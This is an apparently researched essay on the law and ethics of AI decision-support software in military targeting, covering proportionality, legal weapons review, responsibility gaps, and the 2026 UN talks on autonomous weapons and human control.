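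Commanders often cite lack of time, which is a good excuse when an enemy launcher is about to fire. It is much weaker when the attacker chose when to start the war and how many sites to hit on the first day, as the United States and Israel did before the strike on the school in Minab. The duty to call off an attack is also hard to meet with a drone that has lost its radio link. The pilot can no longer stop it, so he has to consider before locking on whether civilians might come near the target.

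### Proportionality as a calculation

The protocol forbids an attack even on a real military target if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". No treaty specifies how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify. In 2003 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied the test of what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected.

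Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that decision-support systems may reduce the proportionality judgment to a calculation. Some militaries were already moving that way before AI by setting a cutoff for expected civilian deaths from a strike. Software can produce these estimates faster and for many more targets. Dorsey fears that commanders will then do less of the weighing themselves and approve unlawful attacks that an algorithm's output seems to justify.

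Suppose the cutoff is ten civilian deaths and the software predicts five for each of two strikes. One would destroy a launcher about to fire at a city, and the other a supply truck stuck in mud. Both fall below the cutoff, but killing five civilians to destroy the truck would very probably be excessive.

A single number can also hide a danger. If a strike has a 90% chance of killing no civilians and a 10% chance of killing 20, the expected number of deaths is:

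0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 2

A commander who sees only the "2" does not learn that the building may be full of people.

Dorsey accepts that the same tools can help protect civilians, though the paper concentrates on the risks. Blanchard and Bruun mention a suggestion that software could improve estimates of civilian harm by mapping critical infrastructure. A planner who learns that a substation also powers a hospital might choose a different target, or a different way of cutting the power.

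Both arguments can be right, because software can help estimate how many people are in a building, but deciding whether their deaths would be excessive is not a question of fact. Investigators can also later compare a written estimate with what happened, which they can't do with a commander's unrecorded judgement. Critics of numerical estimates tend to underrate this advantage.

Nobody knows how often commanders stop weighing once they have a number, and finding out would take experiments with real commanders. Israeli officers described an allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for any junior militant, which is close to what Dorsey fears. By their account, though, the army set that number, not the software.

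### Legal review of new software

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by the article but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

A missile clearly needs such a review. Lawyers disagree about whether software that ranks buildings needs one, since it is not a weapon. But if an army regularly bombs whichever building the software ranks first, the software looks very much like part of a method of warfare, and there is a good case for reviewing it.

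A useful legal review would cover how staff use the software as well as the software itself, including who checks the output and how long they have, because a list of suggested targets that is harmless when analysts check every entry could lead to unlawful attacks if they check none. The review would also need repeating whenever the software changed substantially, as Maven's has. Governments rarely publish these reviews, so outsiders can't easily tell whether any of this happens.

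### Who can answer for a wrong recommendation

Suppose software ranks a former barracks, now a clinic, first on a list of suggested targets. An operator approves the target in 20 seconds, a commander orders the strike, and the bomb kills patients.

To convict the operator of a war crime, a prosecutor would normally have to prove that he meant to attack civilians or knew that the building was civilian. Some tribunals have also accepted recklessness, which means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway, but carelessness alone is usually not enough. After American forces destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the US military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a crime because, it said, none of them had intended to hit a hospital. Automation bias may help the defense, since the more an operator trusted the machine, the easier it is to show that he sincerely believed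 it. The military can still punish him under military law for neglecting his duty.

A commander is guilty if he knowingly orders an unlawful attack. He can also be liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by people under his effective control, if he knew or had reason to know about them. This second kind of liability, called command responsibility, requires a crime by a subordinate. If an operator made an honest mistake, there was no crime, and a court can't treat the software as a subordinate. If someone had warned the commander that the target list was out of date, it would be easier to prove he was reckless.

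A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no individual is proven guilty. This suits mistakes that many people contributed to. The claimant must still show that the state broke a legal obligation, and the government may reply that it took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable mistake. The claimant must also find a court that can hear the case, and the International Court of Justice can do so only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran sued the United States there in 1989 over Flight 655. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

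People who sue the developer generally have to prove that its product was defective and that the defect caused the deaths. Criminal liability would require much more, such as knowingly helping someone commit a crime. Families of Flight 655's passengers sued companies that built the Aegis system, but an American appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, holding that US law barred such claims arising from combat. American contractors have another defense if they followed government-approved specifications and warned the government about dangers they knew of. A company that hid a flaw would be in a weaker position. A developer may also be unable to say what its product did, as Anthropic's chief executive was in the case of Minab.

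In the clinic example, the state is the most likely to be legally responsible and perhaps the hardest to bring before a court. Each individual may have a plausible defense.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a related problem long before Maven, in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He starts from the ordinary idea that people deserve blame only for what they could understand and control. The maker of a machine that keeps learning can't fully predict what it will do, and its operator can't fully control it. If the machine hurts someone, neither of them meets the usual conditions for blame.

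In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argues that there may be no one who can fairly be held responsible when an autonomous weapon kills. The programmer can say that he disclosed the weapon's limits and that it was built to make its own choices. Blaming the commander seems unfair if he could not have predicted what it would attack. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow believes that waging war justly requires someone who can be held responsible for the deaths, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

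The usual reply is that commanders and states remain responsible under existing law. A commander who releases a weapon knowing that he can't predict its targets can be blamed for that choice, much like one who fires artillery into a town hidden by fog. This reply is strong when the danger was known, but weaker when everyone behaved reasonably and the machine failed in a way nobody had foreseen.

Decision support may still leave a responsibility gap, even though a person approves each target. If everything that person knew about the target came from the software, he may not have understood enough to deserve most of the blame.

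In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish warns that the human operator of an automated system may be blamed for failures he had little control over. She compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator, by taking the blame, protects the technology and the organization behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

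Older military cases fit her argument only partly. The US Navy punished nobody for the *Vincennes* shootdown, and the British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown did not single out the Patriot crew. After Minab, anonymous officials soon suggested human error, but there is no public sign that any individual has been punished. Armed forces seem at least as likely to blame nobody as to blame the nearest operator.

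Better records would help with both problems. If the system stored what the operator saw, how long they looked at it and which software version produced it, investigators could tell a careless approval from one that a careful person would also have given. They could also trace the mistake to a bad database entry or a faulty model.

### Why rules for weapons can miss advice

Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems can make the same mistake about a target, but Blanchard and Bruun show that they need different precautions. For autonomous weapons, these include limits on target types, area and duration, and a way for the operator to stop the attack. For decision support, the important precaution is making sure users can challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output.

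The strike on the clinic follows all the weapon rules but still kills the patients. The clinic is inside the permitted area, it is labelled "barracks", which is a permitted type of target, and the attack ends within the permitted time. An officer could stop the strike at any moment, but she doesn't because she believes the label.

Decision-support software can influence the choice of targets weeks before a mission, whereas autonomous weapons act only during it. Such software can also raise legal questions outside the law of war, including human rights questions when it relies on mass surveillance, as Lavender reportedly did.

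Blanchard and Bruun consider three options for governments: add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process for it, or take no specific approach. They think the similarities and differences between decision support and autonomous weapons could justify any of these, and recommend that states consider whether a separate process is needed. Adding decision support to the existing talks would make use of years of work on human control. But states have already struggled to agree on weapons in those talks, and a wider subject would give opponents more to object to.

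### The draft text

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In 2023, according to a United Nations transcript, they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be a treaty.

A draft from November 2024, quoted by Dorsey, covers weapons that can identify or select a target and engage it "without intervention by a human user in the execution of these tasks". By December 2025, the CCW GGE's *Rolling Text* (2025) prohibited using such weapons to attack civilians, barred states from making or acquiring any that could not be used lawfully, and called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Much of this repeats existing law, which already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon,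 but the wording on human control had the most potential to add to that law.

Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. But on September 4, 2026, the last day of the experts' final session, opposition from the United States and Russia put any agreement in doubt (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The group still adopted a report that day, in a weaker form.

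The Washington Post later reported that the United States and Russia had forced the removal of several safeguards. According to IANS's summary of the report, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), one safeguard required humans to review targets selected by AI. A summary by China's state news agency, 谭's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), adds that requirements for systems to be predictable and reliable and for users to consider ethics were also deleted. The changes were made in a closed meeting, with the UN's cameras off and outside observers gone. The two countries each had about ten lawyers working on the text, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

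The human review clause matters most here because it covered the step where software proposes a target and a person has to check it. Its removal is also odd on the American side, since the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons has similar provisions. A government may refuse an international rule because it can't rewrite it the way it can rewrite its own policy.

In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the final report left out some of the experts' progress but was still a sufficient basis for negotiations.

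### The November 2026 conference

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the convention's review conference in Geneva start negotiations on a binding agreement. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a Stop Killer Robots count of 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Supporters argue that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind.

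The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology. Israel was also opposed, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026). A United Nations transcript shows that Turkey had told the experts their work should not become a step toward a binding treaty.

In a June paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) asked states to use the conference to launch negotiations on a new binding protocol. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes two bans that the ICRC and the UN seek, one on weapons whose effects the operator can't predict and one on autonomous weapons that target people.

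*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank during the week. Løvold's organization, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies reported the same outcome.

| Stage | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
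| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument", including prohibitions and restrictions |
| By 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. The experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028. States will not decide whether it should be binding until that work is done, and any one of them could block the decision.

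The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". A diplomat from a country that wants new laws told Farge that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The diplomat's view seems about right, since the talks did not collapse but the states that make many of these weapons promised nothing.

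Some supporters now want to negotiate a treaty outside this convention, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Many members of those treaties destroyed their stocks, but the United States and Russia never joined either one, and since 2025 several of Russia's neighbors have moved to leave the landmine treaty. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could come much sooner than one that needs Russia's consent, but it would probably not bind Russia or the United States.

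### Whether the talks cover decision support

The definition that Dorsey quotes excludes Maven, Lavender and Gospel from the talks, because these systems don't engage targets and a person intervenes before anyone fires.

An earlier draft might have covered some borderline cases. *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), by the advocacy group Article 36, quotes a passage extending the description to weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation". That might have included an armed drone whose operator clicks "accept" without looking. But the draft excluded autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so a system that only produces target lists would still have fallen outside it, however quickly officers approved the names.

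The ban on autonomous weapons that target people would leave a similar gap. JURIST quotes a Red Cross expert who objected that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". That description fits Lavender's scores rather well, but the ban would not apply to Lavender because it controls no weapon.

The new mandate is again for an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, so decision support will probably stay outside it unless the parties agree to widen the subject. Governments also discuss military AI more broadly in the UN General Assembly and at a series of international summits, which may be better places to start discussing decision support.

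### Competing tests of human control

The Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". The experts' draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which allows for different situations, but compliance with it is easier to claim. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair asked in 2025 whether control could be indirect, exercised before the system selects a target. If it can, an officer who programs a drone to attack tanks in a certain valley for the next hour may have exercised all the control required.

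Delegates even argued about word order. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original wording but accepted "control and human judgment" because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Turkey said the references to control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control over a weapon. Under Turkey's interpretation, an army that already follows the laws of war would not have to change anything.

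The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more demanding test in 2018. First, a system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it and to relevant changes in its surroundings. Second, its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands its abilities and their own responsibility for it.

Governments have not settled what their phrases require, so the table gives a plausible reading of each test.

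| Test | A drone that hunts tanks | A ranked list of buildings |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every attack | An operator confirms each tank | An officer approves each building, even if only for 20 seconds |
| Context-appropriate judgment and control | Limits on area, time and targets may be enough | A target planned for months gets a much fuller check than a moving launcher |
| Meaningful human control | The operator can predict what it will attack and can stop it | The reviewer sees the evidence, has time to check it and can refuse |
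| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's test | It breaks off if a bus stops beside the tank, and someone responsible understands its limits | A barracks drops off the list once it becomes a clinic, and someone responsible knows how the ranking can fail |

Requiring a person to approve every attack is the easiest test to verify, but also the easiest to satisfy without real control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's test would catch the most errors, but no drone in use is known to pass it. For ranked target lists, "meaningful human control" seems the most useful standard, provided someone measures it. Inspectors could check how long reviewers spent on each target, what evidence they opened and how often they rejected one. If a unit had approved 1,000 targets in a row, its commander would have to show that the list was unusually good or admit that nobody was really checking it.
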